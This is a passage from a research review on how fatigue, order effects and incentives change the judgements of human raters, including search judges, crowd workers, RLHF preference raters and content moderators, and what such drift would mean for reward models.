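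Donoghue and Sgammato's remedy requires answers to have been scored twice on the first occasion. The analyst takes the answers that originally got a 2 and compares the second scores they received then with the scores that similar answers receive now. If 80% got a second 2 then and 80% do now, there is no sign of drift. If only 70% do now, raters have become stricter. The analyst does this for each original score and combines the results. In simulations, only this kind of comparison worked reliably, while the usual test of the change in average scores did not.

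Rescoring could also show whether scoring changes during a shift. A manager could select answers by when in the shift they were first scored, regardless of their original scores, and give them to rested raters in random order. If late answers gained more on rescoring than early ones, the original raters had probably become stricter during the shift.

### From test answers to model answers

Test scorers learn the scale before they start scoring. Palermo's raters studied a scoring guide and sample answers, practised with feedback, and had to score at least seven of ten answers correctly. *The influence of training and experience on rater performance* (2016) reports that training brought 20 experienced English teachers closer to the reference scores for TOEFL speaking answers, while later experience seemed to add little. A person who rates model answers without such training may still be getting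 better at the task during the first shifts, which can hide the effects of fatigue.

Changes in severity matter when people score model answers one at a time, as in test scoring, but much less for preference ratings. In Huang's notation, a rater with severity δ compares answers of quality θ₁ and θ₂ as θ₁ − δ and θ₂ − δ, so δ cancels out, and a tired rater who becomes harsher towards both answers will still prefer the same one. Inconsistency can change which answer the rater prefers, so the loss of consistency in Ling and colleagues' longer shifts is more relevant to preference ratings than a change in severity.

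Known correct scores are harder to obtain for preferences than for writing tests. Experts can agree on what a 2 means in a school writing test, but careful people may disagree about which of two chatbot answers is more helpful. Pairs with a clear winner can be used to check raters, but most are too easy to reveal fatigue.

A TOEFL speaking answer lasts a minute at most, and the recording sets the pace. Model answers range from one line to several pages, and a rater who wants to leave on time can hurry by skimming them. The results for spoken answers may therefore understate the end-of-shift effect in rating long texts, so the two-hour session that worked best for TOEFL raters is a reasonable schedule to test with people who rate model answers, but not an established limit for them.

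## Search-result judges and crowd labellers

Search companies pay people to score how well a web page answers a query, then average the scores to decide whether a new version of the search engine is better than the old one. Like scorers of language tests, these judges mark one short item after another against written guidelines, but they may work at any hour.

In *The Crowd is Made of People*, Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022) analysed several hundred thousand scores that judges around the world gave to Bing search results. The judges rated each page as bad, fair, good, excellent or perfect, and the researchers converted these ratings to scores of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100.

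These judges had read tens of pages of guidelines and examples and passed a qualifying test. Microsoft regularly compared their scores with those of other judges and specialist auditors, and paid them by the hour, so they earned nothing extra by hurrying. Thomas and colleagues expect larger effects among people with less training and more reason to work fast.

### Scores over a session

The researchers counted a run of scores as one session if it had no break longer than an hour. Within a session, judges saw the queries and pages available at the time in random order. Scores rose by 1.09 points per hour. The gap between successive scores shrank by 0.016 points per page, and judges spent 0.16 seconds less on each page than on the one before.

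A rise of 1.09 points is the same as moving one page in 23 up by one rating. Judges differed from each other by much more, with a gap of 13 points between a judge a quarter of the way up the range and one three-quarters of the way up. But versions of Bing usually differ by only a few points, so which version looks better can depend on when judges score each one.

The researchers also estimated the rise as 0.013 points per page. Together, the two estimates imply that judges rated about 84 pages an hour, or one every 43 seconds. At that pace, they would be spending about 13 seconds less per page after an hour, roughly a quarter less than at the start. If the time per page kept falling at this rate, it would reach zero after about 300 pages, so the estimate describes only part of a long session.

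### Less effort or more skill

Thomas and colleagues attribute these changes to mental fatigue. The guidelines ask judges to consider several qualities besides the topic, such as the expertise behind a page and whether it suits the searcher's location. Checking these takes effort, and a tired judge may find it easier to assume a page is adequate. Growing fluency would explain why judges got faster, but the researchers argue it would not explain why their scores converged on good ratings. They also consider whether the screen layout made the good ratings easier to click, but think fatigue is more likely.

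Without correct answers, however, the data cannot show whether the later scores were worse. A judge who is becoming more accurate could produce the same pattern. Suppose that 80% of pages deserve 75 points and the rest deserve 25. One judge, who is still learning, rates 10% of pages at random at first but only 5% later. Another starts out perfect but later gives 75 points to 10% of pages without reading them. Both judges give 75 points more often over time, although the first is becoming more accurate.

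| Judge | Average score | Average gap between successive scores | Wrong scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning, early | 63.5 | 19.7 | 8% |
| Learning, late | 64.3 | 17.9 | 4% |
| Tiring, early | 65.0 | 16.0 | 0% |
| Tiring, late | 66.0 | 14.8 | 2% |

Both judges' scores rise by about a point and become more alike. Both may also speed up, one through practice and the other by not reading. The practised judge makes half as many errors as before, while the other has begun to make errors.

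Some details favour fatigue. The Bing judges were already trained, and lasting skill would not disappear after an hour's break. They might still have needed to warm up at the start of each session, and some evidence suggests they did. The second score in a session was more likely than chance to match the first, but this tendency faded after about ten pages, perhaps because judges were adjusting their sense of the scale. Ten pages take less than ten minutes, so such warming up is unlikely to explain a rise that continues for an hour.

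Judges also rated a website half a point higher for each time they had seen it before. But the number of times they had seen a site was almost unrelated to the time spent in the session, so familiarity does not explain the rise either.

Microsoft's labelling platform uses check items, which Thomas and colleagues analysed in a separate study of more than 300 million small tasks. Accuracy was 0.3% lower for each additional kind of task a judge worked on in a day. The researchers did not compare accuracy by time in session, which could have shown whether tired judges made more mistakes.

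### Time of day

Time of day affected judges' scores more than an extra hour of work did. Scores were almost 2 points above average at 2 p.m. local time and much lower between 2 a.m. and 6 a.m. The highest and lowest hours differed by 6.5 points. The effect remained after the researchers adjusted for each judge's usual level of scoring, so stricter judges working at night do not fully explain it. Thomas and colleagues suggest that mood may be responsible, citing research in which people awake overnight smiled less.

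The day of the week mattered less, with a range of about 2 points, and the pattern varied by country. For example, judges in the United States gave higher scores at weekends, and judges in Spain gave very low scores on Mondays.

The night-time results are hard to reconcile with the fatigue explanation. During the day, scores rose as judges worked longer, but overnight they fell. If tired judges assume that pages are adequate, their scores should rise at night too. The daytime rise was also steepest at 8 a.m., when few people are worn out, and at 5 p.m. Thomas and colleagues describe the rise at these hours as 23 times higher. The comparison is presumably with an hour that had almost no trend, because at 23 times the average rise, scores would climb by a whole rating every hour.

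Judges' desire to leave on time might contribute to the rise at 5 p.m., but it would not explain the equally steep rise at 8 a.m. The study does not report when each judge was due to finish, so it cannot separate the effect of time worked from that of time remaining in the shift.

Many judges may change their scoring at once. In April 2021, the score for one part of Bing dropped by almost 1.5 points, though it normally varied by about 0.1 from day to day. The drop came mainly from judges in a few countries, and Thomas and colleagues knew of no change to the search engine that could explain it. When they collected new scores, the score returned to normal. A major religious festival had begun as the scores fell, and many people observed it in most of the countries with the biggest changes. The researchers suspect that judges were tired or hungry, but could not confirm this. If so, asking a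 second judge in the same country would not have revealed the problem.

### Stable quality over months

In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2017) reached a more reassuring conclusion about crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. They examined nine million annotations from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for such tasks. Some workers described parts of images, others wrote questions and answers about images, and others checked whether those questions and answers were right. The image descriptions took nine months to collect, and the other two data sets took three months each.

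The researchers counted a description or a question and answer as correct if most of the workers who checked it approved, and they scored the checkers by how often they agreed with the majority. The majority's verdict was fairly reliable. It matched the researchers' own on 98.2% of 1,000 items, and when new workers checked 15,000 items six months later, they reached the same verdict on 99.3%.

The table shows average accuracy for people who completed at least 100 tasks, which took five to seven hours in total.

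| Task | Workers | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Hata and colleagues conclude that the quality of workers' output hardly changes and consider the small declines insignificant. For image descriptions, though, the share of errors rose from 2.1% to 3.4%, a larger relative change than the fall in accuracy.

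Workers also became faster and more repetitive. Checkers sped up by about 25%. The share of two-word sequences that were unique fell from 82.4% to 78.4% in the image descriptions and from 60.7% to 54.0% in the questions and answers. About 7% of the people describing images, and 2% of those writing questions, relied on sentences that would suit almost any picture. A majority vote would not penalise these sentences, because they were true.

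Hata and colleagues suggest that accuracy stayed stable because crowd workers can stop or take a break when tired, and because they stick to a way of working once it gets their answers accepted. To test whether workers merely do enough to get paid, the researchers randomly assigned 1,134 people to a task that required either 70% or 96% accuracy on check items. Some could see the requirement and their own rating, and others could not. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four groups, so workers did not lower their standards when the requirement was easy.

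The requirement did affect who stayed. Of 267 workers who could see that they needed a 96% rating, 200 stopped after falling below it. Average quality can stay high because struggling workers leave. The check items were also deliberately obvious. One paired the description "a very tall sailboat" with a picture of a woman in a white dress, a mismatch that a tired worker would probably still catch.

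The long-term figures leave out people who quit early, including any who stopped because they were bored or tired. Only 128 of the 2,179 people who wrote questions completed 100 tasks. An employer who requires every rater to finish a shift therefore cannot assume that they will all be as consistent as the few who chose to continue.

### Hours and months

The Bing and Mechanical Turk results are compatible because they cover different periods and measure different things. Hata and colleagues tracked workers' accuracy by the share of their total work they had completed. Like Palermo's study of test scorers, which measured time in days, this method could miss a decline within each day. If workers' accuracy fell from 90% to 80% in every session and recovered overnight, it would average 85% at the start, in the middle and at the end of their time on the task.

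In both studies, people became faster and their answers became more alike. Thomas and colleagues interpret this as less effort, whereas Hata and colleagues interpret it as practice. The practice interpretation is more secure for the Mechanical Turk workers because there is evidence of their accuracy. Their time per check also fell quickly at first and then gradually levelled off, as is usual with practice. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports a similar pattern, which it attributes to learning, among people who judged whether statements were true. They sped up over the first few statements and kept a steady pace after the fourth. Thomas and colleagues fitted only a straight line to the times at Bing, so it is unclear whether those times followed the same curve.

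Both studies also predate chatbots that can do much of a crowd worker's labelling. Among newer studies, *Minority Reports* (2025) comes closest to tracking quality over a working day. It examines how often people labelling objects in images disagreed with the majority. On some days in one data set, this rate started high, fell, and rose again later. Workers may have warmed up, then become tired or wanted to finish. But each hour's rate covers whoever was working then, so the pattern could also come from different people working at different times of day.

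Individual workers can have good and bad spells even if their long-term average is stable. *A Dataset for the Validation of Truth Inference Algorithms* (2024) examines two workers with more than 50,000 labels each. Their accuracy on one set of tasks was moderately correlated with their accuracy on nearby sets, at just over 0.3. The cause may be the worker's condition or the grouping of similarly difficult tasks.

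Smaller experiments generally found no decline. *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2024) limited how long people could look at each image and found consistent performance throughout. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023), accuracy tended to rise as people labelled more images. But the improvement came mainly from images without a barrier. People may have come to need more evidence before reporting a barrier, which can raise overall accuracy even if they do not get better at finding barriers.

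### The effect of earlier items

A similar shift occurs when people label hate speech. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, summarises a 2024 study conducted with four colleagues, which found that people became less likely to call a statement hateful or offensive as they labelled more items. The effect was statistically significant but small.

Hate-speech labellers and Bing judges both became more lenient as they went on, with the labellers flagging fewer statements and the judges giving higher scores. Tiredness could explain both changes, but the labellers may instead have got used to offensive language or found the remaining statements milder than they expected. People disagree about what counts as offensive, so it's hard to say whether the earlier or later labels were better.

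In another of Beck's experiments, people checked labels they believed came from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a mistake if they had to do the extra work of supplying the right value themselves.

The previous item can also influence a rating. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found such effects in three sets of crowd labels (*Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, 2017). After giving one label, people could be more or less likely to give it again, and a poor item could raise or lower the next item's score. Averaging people's scores does not remove the effect if everyone rates the items in the same order.

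At Bing, the first score of a session predicted later ones. Later scores were 47% more likely than usual to be "perfect" when judges began with "perfect", and 9% more likely to be "bad" when they began with "bad". Thomas and colleagues contrast this result with an earlier experiment by Scholer and colleagues, in which judges who had first seen 20 high-quality documents became stricter about the next 28. An unusual batch of items at the start of a session can therefore change later scores even if the judges are not tired.

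### Changes over a labelling campaign

When labelling takes weeks, quality can also decline for reasons unrelated to session length. For *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024), people completed a training session and then labelled paraphrases in news interviews. Those who joined the project later passed fewer quality checks and took longer. They had not been working on the task for weeks, so they could not have been tired of it. The researchers did not know the cause, but they recruited everyone at once for later studies.

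In the May 2026 study of Setswana tweets described earlier, Abdulmumin and colleagues followed the same three students throughout. The students' runs of identical labels grew longer as their agreement fell. The longer runs came mainly from two of the students, and from the fifth batch onward these two more often gave the same label five or more times in a row. Agreement dropped most sharply between the fourth and fifth batches, from 0.82 to 0.64.

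The researchers suspect that the students had become less engaged. Harder tweets are a less likely cause, because neither a tweet's length nor the difficulty of identifying its language explained the disagreements. But the students' other commitments may have mattered more than the number of tweets they had labelled. The fifth batch coincided with their tests and deadlines, and they spread the seventh over a month, finishing just before the university paused non-academic activities.

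The high agreement at the start may also be misleading. All three students labelled 901 tweets within a minute of one another, so they may have been sitting in the same room, although they could not see each other's labels in the software. If they sometimes discussed difficult tweets, agreement would have fallen when they began working separately, even if each student was as careful as before.

The study had only three students, too few to show that raters in general behave this way. If run lengths were as likely to rise as to fall, all three students would show an increase by chance one time in eight. Thousands of tweets make the estimates for each student more precise, but the results still come from three students in one semester.

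*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (October 2026) used a better test of whether individual raters change. Two people judged whether a common sentence pattern in research papers was annoying. The items came in random order, and 80 of them appeared twice without the raters knowing. One rater labelled 61 of the repeated items the same way both times, and the other labelled 67 the same way.

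The second rater called 5.6% of the sentences from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so this rater did not become stricter or more lenient during a session. The researchers had analysed the first batch before the second began, so knowing the early results might have influenced the rater's later judgements.

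## Raters who compare language-model answers

Bing's judges score one page at a time, while a preference rating usually compares two answers to the same prompt. There is little direct evidence on how preference ratings change over a shift. The few relevant studies are small, cover a different task, or measure pace instead of accuracy. It is easier to work out which late-shift errors would damage the trained model if they occurred.

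### From a choice to a training signal

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) describe the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. Developers first train a language model on examples of good answers. Raters then compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to score answers. Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the version they started with.

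The scores come from a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If two answers have scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the chance that a rater prefers the first is

*P* = exp(*r*₁) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂))

*P* depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding the same amount to both leaves it unchanged. Solving the formula for the gap gives ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)). If raters prefer the first answer 80% of the time, the reward model should learn a gap of ln 4, or about 1.39.

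In the ideal case, the last stage of training multiplies the odds that the model gives the first answer rather than the second by exp(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.5, a gap of 1.39 multiplies those odds by about 16.

### A rater who sometimes guesses

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, name exhaustion and lack of expertise as common reasons for poor ratings. In their model, a rater judges each pair carefully with probability η and otherwise picks an answer at random. If careful raters prefer the better answer with probability *p*, the rate that the developer observes is

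η*p* + (1 − η)/2

Suppose *p* is 80% and η falls from 1 to 0.8. The observed rate drops to 74%, and the learned gap shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05. With β at 0.5, training now multiplies the ratio of the better answer's probability to the worse one's by only 8. The table shows the same fall in care for pairs that are harder and easier to judge.

| Careful raters prefer the better answer | Observed rate at η = 0.8 | Gap at η = 1 | Gap at η = 0.8 |
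|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 80% | 74% | 1.39 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 89% | 4.60 | 2.11 |

Guessing shrinks the measured gap between two answers, and shrinks large gaps most, but it never reverses their order. At η = 0.8 the observed rate cannot exceed 90%, so the gap cannot exceed 2.20 however bad the worse answer is. The model probably overstates this effect, because Liu and colleagues give η the same value for every pair, but a tired rater can still reject obvious nonsense at a glance. The model fits better when the fault is a single dangerous sentence in the middle of a long answer.

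The observed rate is linear in η, so if pairs arrive in random order, a rater whose η falls steadily from 1 to 0.6 over the day produces the same data on average as one who stays at 0.8. But if a coordinator saves one kind of prompt for the afternoon, such as medical questions, the reward model would learn smaller reward gaps between medical answers than between other answers.

A developer can partly compensate for guessing by collecting more ratings. When two answers are closely matched, the developer needs about 1.56 (1/0.8²) times as many ratings to establish with the same confidence which one people prefer.

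### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

If raters became more generous as the day went on, as the Bing judges did, the change would cancel out within each pair, just as a test scorer's severity does, but only if the rater judged the two answers together. If a developer built a pair from separate scores, one given at nine in the morning and the other at five in the afternoon, the developer would mistake some of the added generosity for higher quality in the answer scored later.

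A growing habit of choosing the first answer does not cancel in the same way. Suppose a rater reads four of every five pairs carefully and picks the first answer on the fifth. With *p* at 80%, the better answer wins 84% of the time when it comes first and 64% when it comes second. If the software puts the answers in random order, these rates average 74%, the same as if the rater had guessed on the fifth pair. If the new model's answers always come first, the habit favours the new model.

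Randomizing the order of the answers doesn't remove a bias toward length, because the longer answer is longer in either position. If a rater picks the longer answer on every fifth pair just because it is longer, then the longer of two equally good answers wins 60% of the time, and the reward model learns to score it 0.41 higher for length alone. More ratings from people with the same habit make the estimate of that gap more precise but don't remove it.

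*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists a preference for longer answers among the common errors in preference data. But in the public votes analysed in *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions using BERTopic* (2025), the shorter answer won 57.9% of the time, perhaps because the better models wrote more concisely. The model labelled A won 34.9% of comparisons, the model labelled B won 34.2%, and the rest were ties. If the labels match the answers' positions on the screen, these voters barely favoured either side. These figures are averages over chatbot users' votes, so they don't show how paid raters judge answers in the last hour of a shift.

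Having several raters compare the same pair reduces errors from guessing but can strengthen a habit they share. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public data set from the chip company NVIDIA, three to five people rated each sample independently. If a rater who never guesses picks the better answer 80% of the time, a majority vote of three raters who each guess on one pair in five would pick it 83% of the time. But if each rater chooses the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the majority would choose it 65% of the time with three raters and 68% with five.

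Rating software can also reintroduce position bias by showing every rater the answers in the same order. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, the story comparison described earlier, randomised which story appeared first in each pair but showed all seven raters the same order. A shared tendency to choose the first story would therefore have favoured the same story in all seven ratings of a pair. This bias would tend to average out over the 60 pairs, but it could make the result for any single pair misleading.

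### Hourly losses in a small experiment

In *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, Yimin Du reports on fifteen professional annotators who compared answers and summaries, with five people using each of three methods. The quality of their preference ratings fell by 0.08 an hour among those who only chose an answer, by 0.06 among those who used a five-point scale, and by 0.03 among those who used sliders. The sliders showed how far they supported and opposed each answer, and whatever was left over counted as hesitation.

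Du never defines the "quality" in these rates, and none of the likely meanings gives a believable result:

- Agreement between raters averaged 0.67 in the group that simply chose. At a loss of 0.08 an hour, it would reach zero after little more than eight hours.
- The same group's agreement with their own earlier choices was 0.73. At that rate of loss, they would be down to the level of coin tosses in under three hours.
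- If 0.08 means 8% of the current value, the raters would lose about half of their quality, however measured, in an eight-hour day.
- Du does give a formula for a quality score, but it uses the hesitation that only the slider group recorded, so it cannot have produced the figures for the other two groups.

Du also leaves out how long the sessions lasted, how often he measured quality, whether the raters took breaks and how uncertain the rates are. Five people per method are too few to rank the methods anyway. Self-agreement was 0.73 in the first group and 0.84 in the slider group, but if the published standard deviations describe differences between raters, the gap could easily be due to chance.

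Other parts of the paper contain errors. Du writes that the groups rated the same examples, but also that the overlap between them was 20%. His formula for combining ratings would turn a single rating with 80% support into one with 20%. The hourly rates are unusable as estimates of fatigue. But the idea that people tire less when they can record their uncertainty is still worth testing.

### Steady performance at following directions

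*On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions* (Zhao, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) used a much clearer measure on a different task. In the study, 37 people followed written directions through virtual buildings made from panoramic photographs of real ones. Computer programs wrote some of the directions and people wrote others, and the researchers planted mistakes in some of the human-written ones. Every set of directions had a known route and destination, so the researchers could measure success without relying on anyone's opinion.

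The researchers worried that people would learn to recognize the planted mistakes, so they put each person's attempts in order and averaged them in blocks of 50. Across 11,886 attempts, performance showed no systematic drift. They credit this partly to the random order of the directions and partly to nobody knowing which ones contained planted mistakes.

Each person in the study made about 320 attempts on average, at roughly 50 seconds each, for a total of only about four and a half hours. The researchers tracked the number of attempts, not the hours worked, so people could have done the work in one afternoon or in several short sessions with rest in between. Practice may also have made up for some tiredness. A rater who skims two long answers gets no warning of a mistake, unlike someone following directions, who quickly finds out when they are lost.

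The people who compared stories did a task much closer to preference rating, and their reports are mildly reassuring. They had a week to work through the 60 pairs and chose when to do so. In a survey afterwards, four of the seven said they had felt no fatigue. Of the other three, one thought fatigue would have changed their ratings, and two answered "maybe".

Agreement between these raters was 0.07, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers attribute the low agreement mostly to differences in taste. Because agreement had almost no room to fall, it could not have shown whether the raters became less careful.

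### Checking raters without correct answers

To measure how much a rater's judgments worsen late in a shift, a developer can ask an expert to judge some of the same pairs of answers, or give the rater some pairs twice. Liu and colleagues compared the two methods.

Expert checks work poorly because careful people often disagree. On three of Liu and colleagues' four data sets, an expert would have to check between 100 and 500 ratings to tell a careful rater from a careless one with reasonable confidence, even under the most favourable assumptions. The fourth required far fewer checks because most of its pairs had a clear winner. Liu and colleagues suppose that a rater completes 1,000 comparisons a week. In a forty-hour week that is 25 an hour, so an expert who rechecked everything from a rater's last hour would have far too few ratings to judge that hour.

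Repeated pairs avoid differences in taste, because each rater is compared only with themselves. Liu and colleagues give the chance that the two ratings match as

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ measures how unstable a careful rater's own preferences are. They expect δ to be small. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), however, ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. Choices that people had originally marked as only "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers left them out when they tested models.

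A match rate of 68% means that η(1 − δ) is 0.36. The raters could have been careful on every pair but had unstable preferences, or they could have had perfectly stable preferences but been careful on only about a third of the pairs. The formula fits only roughly because these raters could also call two answers about the same. Liu and colleagues show that repeated pairs work better than expert checks when a careful rater agrees with themselves more reliably than with the expert. That is likely here, but less certain than it would be if δ were small.

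Comparing how often raters match their own answers on pairs repeated early in the shift and on pairs repeated late would help detect fatigue, since a person's tastes should not become less stable just because it is later in the day. But the expected change is small. If raters who matched themselves 68% of the time began to guess on one rating in five, they would rate carefully both times for only 64% of pairs, and the match rate would fall to about 62%. A manager would need about 850 repeated pairs from early in shifts and another 850 from late in shifts to have an 80% chance of detecting this drop, and only a large team could supply that many.

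Showing a rater the same pair twice also fails to detect some habits. A rater who always picks the longer answer will make the same choice both times. Always picking the first answer will show up as inconsistency only if the software swaps the order for the repeat.

A habit of choosing the first answer is easier to catch by counting. When the order is random, a careful rater should choose the first answer about half the time, whatever the prompts are about. If the rater starts choosing it without reading in one of every five pairs, the share rises to 60%, a change that would probably show up in about 200 ratings from late in the shift. Long runs of first answers are also a warning sign, and random order makes them easier to interpret than the runs of identical labels that Abdulmumin and colleagues found.

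Existing labels make poor check items. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people compared chatbot answers from a public data set called HH-RLHF and agreed with its labels only 56.1% of the time, barely more than chance. The data set's own researchers and annotators had agreed 63% of the time. In 200 trials, the experimenters also secretly swapped the answer a person had chosen for the one they had rejected, then asked for their reasons. Some people explained why the answer they had rejected was better. Such loosely held preferences could change over a shift for many reasons besides tiredness, and it would be hard to separate the effect of tiredness from the others without a rested comparison group.

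Outsiders often lack the records for any of these checks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report that the preference data sets available to researchers often include timestamps but don't reliably identify raters. Time on task, breaks and workload are usually missing. Timestamps alone can show that choices differ between morning and evening, but not whether the evening raters had just started work.

### Strain with a shared direction

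Guessing moves the split between two answers towards 50%, but stress might make raters all lean the same way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that people who rate under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional approval, and to like practical advice less. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports inconsistency with a systematic direction in two data sets, but this does not show that strain was the cause.

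Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk base their argument on a simple calculation from two illustrative figures that nobody has measured. They assume that strain affects 20% of ratings and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. The overall rate of choosing it would then rise by 3 points, from 50% to 53% for two otherwise equal answers, and the reward model would learn a gap of 0.12 between them. With a weak penalty in the last stage of training (β = 0.1), that small gap would make the comforting answer 3.3 times as likely as before, relative to the other.

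Hiring more raters would not remove bias from fatigue. Raters who share an employer, a schedule and the same distressing material may also give similar ratings, which makes the bias harder to estimate. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

Direct evidence from preference raters is limited. Most reports of strain come from content moderation and safety labelling. Some preference raters may also do that work, or may see prompts about abuse and self-harm while comparing answers, but public sources don't show how often either happens or whether it changes their choices.

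Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. Only the first concerns the raters themselves, whose preference for unconditional approval should grow with the total time they have been exposed to distressing content. Testing it requires data that companies keep private. The other four concern the trained models:

- The comforting style should be strongest in replies to prompts about trauma or loneliness, and weakest in replies to neutral questions.
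- Models trained with different groups of raters, under different working conditions, should differ most on emotional prompts.
- When a user is distressed, affected models should offer much more approval relative to practical help.
- When a prompt lies between a request for support and a safety risk, affected models should engage supportively more often and give fewer standard refusals.

The most useful test for studying shifts compares a rater's choices within a single session. If strain builds up from the material, choices should drift as the rater's recent work contains more sensitive prompts, after controlling for prompt topic, model version and any change in the instructions. Stable choices would weaken this hypothesis, but drift would not be enough to confirm it, because sensitive prompts could accumulate while the rater is also becoming tired in the ordinary way. Randomly assigning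 prompts to different points in the shift would help separate the two effects.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also plan a pilot study that outsiders can run. It would collect five replies to each of 200 prompts from three versions of Tülu 3, an open language model, saved after successive stages of training. Software would measure features such as how often a reply approves without reservation, how much it hedges and how early it acknowledges the user's feelings. The researchers would first check whether the measures are reliable, then whether they vary together as predicted, and finally whether they differ by kind of prompt and version of the model.

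Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make clear that the pilot cannot show whether tired or distressed raters caused any difference. It is especially unsuited to that question because another model, GPT-4o, rated the newly generated comparisons used to train Tülu 3. Developers may also have good reasons to want a model to be gentler with distressed users than with users asking routine questions. A comforting style in response to distressing prompts is therefore weak evidence about the raters' working conditions.

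### Paying for care

How developers pay raters can affect how carefully the raters work. The people who compared stories each received $100 for the whole job. The fastest spent an average of 131 seconds on each pair and so earned about $46 an hour, while someone taking 418 seconds per pair would have earned about $14. A flat fee therefore rewards speed. Hourly pay, which the Bing judges received, doesn't reward speed, but it doesn't directly reward care either.

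Liu and colleagues model a rater who chooses how carefully to work, η, knowing that care takes effort, and a company that cannot see η. The company checks *n* ratings, then either pays a bonus to raters who pass a threshold or raises pay in proportion to measured quality. Under either scheme, the company does worse than if it could see η directly. Under proportional pay, this loss shrinks as 1/*n*, so checking four times as many ratings cuts it to a quarter. Under the threshold bonus, the same extra checking cuts it only to a little under half.

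In 2025, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan proposed a scheme called Acyclic Peer Agreement in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*. In their model, raters choose how much effort to make and whether to report their preferences truthfully. A well-known weakness of schemes that reward agreement between raters is that people can agree perfectly by all choosing the first answer without reading. Manyika and colleagues set out three conditions for a good scheme, including one aimed at this kind of uninformed agreement, and hoped to prove that theirs meets all three.

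These designs treat low effort as a choice that better pay can change. Liu and colleagues mention exhaustion, but they assume that a rater picks one level of care and keeps it for every pair. Manyika and colleagues do not mention tiredness in their abstract. If effort becomes harder as the day goes on, the same payment will lead to less care in the eighth hour than in the first. A threshold bonus may also fail late in the week, because a rater who is sure of passing or failing gains nothing from further care.

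Mackworth's telephone message suggests that tired people can sometimes do better when given a reason to try, so pay may help raters who are unwilling to make the effort. It is less likely to help those who can no longer follow a long argument at the end of the day. Paying per rating may even lead tired raters to continue when they would otherwise have stopped.

The system in *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* accounts for tiredness by choosing who gets the next item, not by changing the pay. Its designers tested it on simulated annotators over two working days, each divided into three periods, and made fatigue rise whenever an annotator reached a set number of labels. Any benefit they found depends on how closely real raters' fatigue follows that rule.

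## Reviewers of harmful content and of AI agents' code

Preference raters choose the better of two answers, but content moderators and code reviewers decide whether to allow a post or a code change. If they become less careful, harmful posts stay online or faulty code goes into a product.

### Content moderators

Moderators work quickly, and much of the material they review is disturbing. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) cites an estimate of 600 to 800 items a day, or one every 36 to 48 seconds over an eight-hour shift. In *I've Seen Enough* (2025), 19 American moderators reported spending an average of 4.7 hours a day on images that could distress them.

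Researchers have studied moderators' mental health much more than their accuracy, and there is little public evidence on whether moderators make more mistakes late in a shift. In *Awe Versus Aww*, Cook, Cai and Wohn (2022) had 387 people, nearly all with moderation experience, judge social media posts in a simulated task of about 45 minutes. Participants could take a 30-second break after every 20 posts. During the breaks, some saw pictures of baby animals or landscapes, and others saw only the words "Take a break!"

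The pictures didn't help, and among people with more than two years' experience, those who saw them reported more fatigue and distress than those who didn't. The researchers had voted beforehand on which posts broke the rules, so they could have checked whether mistakes increased during the task, but they reported only stress, fatigue and distress. They also measured fatigue only at the end, so the study can't show how it built up.

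*HateBuffer* (2025) tested software that softens the wording of hateful posts before moderators read them. Moderators spent longer on the softened posts, and their fatigue scores stayed about the same.

A large platform could measure late-shift accuracy fairly easily. If a tenth of posts break the rules and each moderator reviews 75 to 100 posts an hour, 20 moderators would see 150 to 200 violations in their first hour and as many in their last. That is close to the 200 needed in each period to detect a fall from 90% to 80% in the share of violations caught. Rested moderators would have to recheck all 3,000 to 4,000 posts from the two hours, without knowing which hour each post came from.

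### Harm labels and inconsistent raters

People also rate how harmful requests to chatbots are, and developers can use these ratings to train and test safety systems. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. This figure does not measure fatigue, because the analysis compares different people rather than the same people early and late in their work.

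Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) collected the ratings for *PluriHarms* by asking 100 people to score the same 150 requests from 0 (harmless) to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater, they divided the variation in scores within a theme by the variation across randomly chosen requests. The higher this ratio, the more inconsistent they considered the rater. They then simulated panels of five raters, counting each score above 50 as a vote for "harmful". They compared panels drawn from all the raters with panels drawn from only the more consistent half or only the less consistent half.

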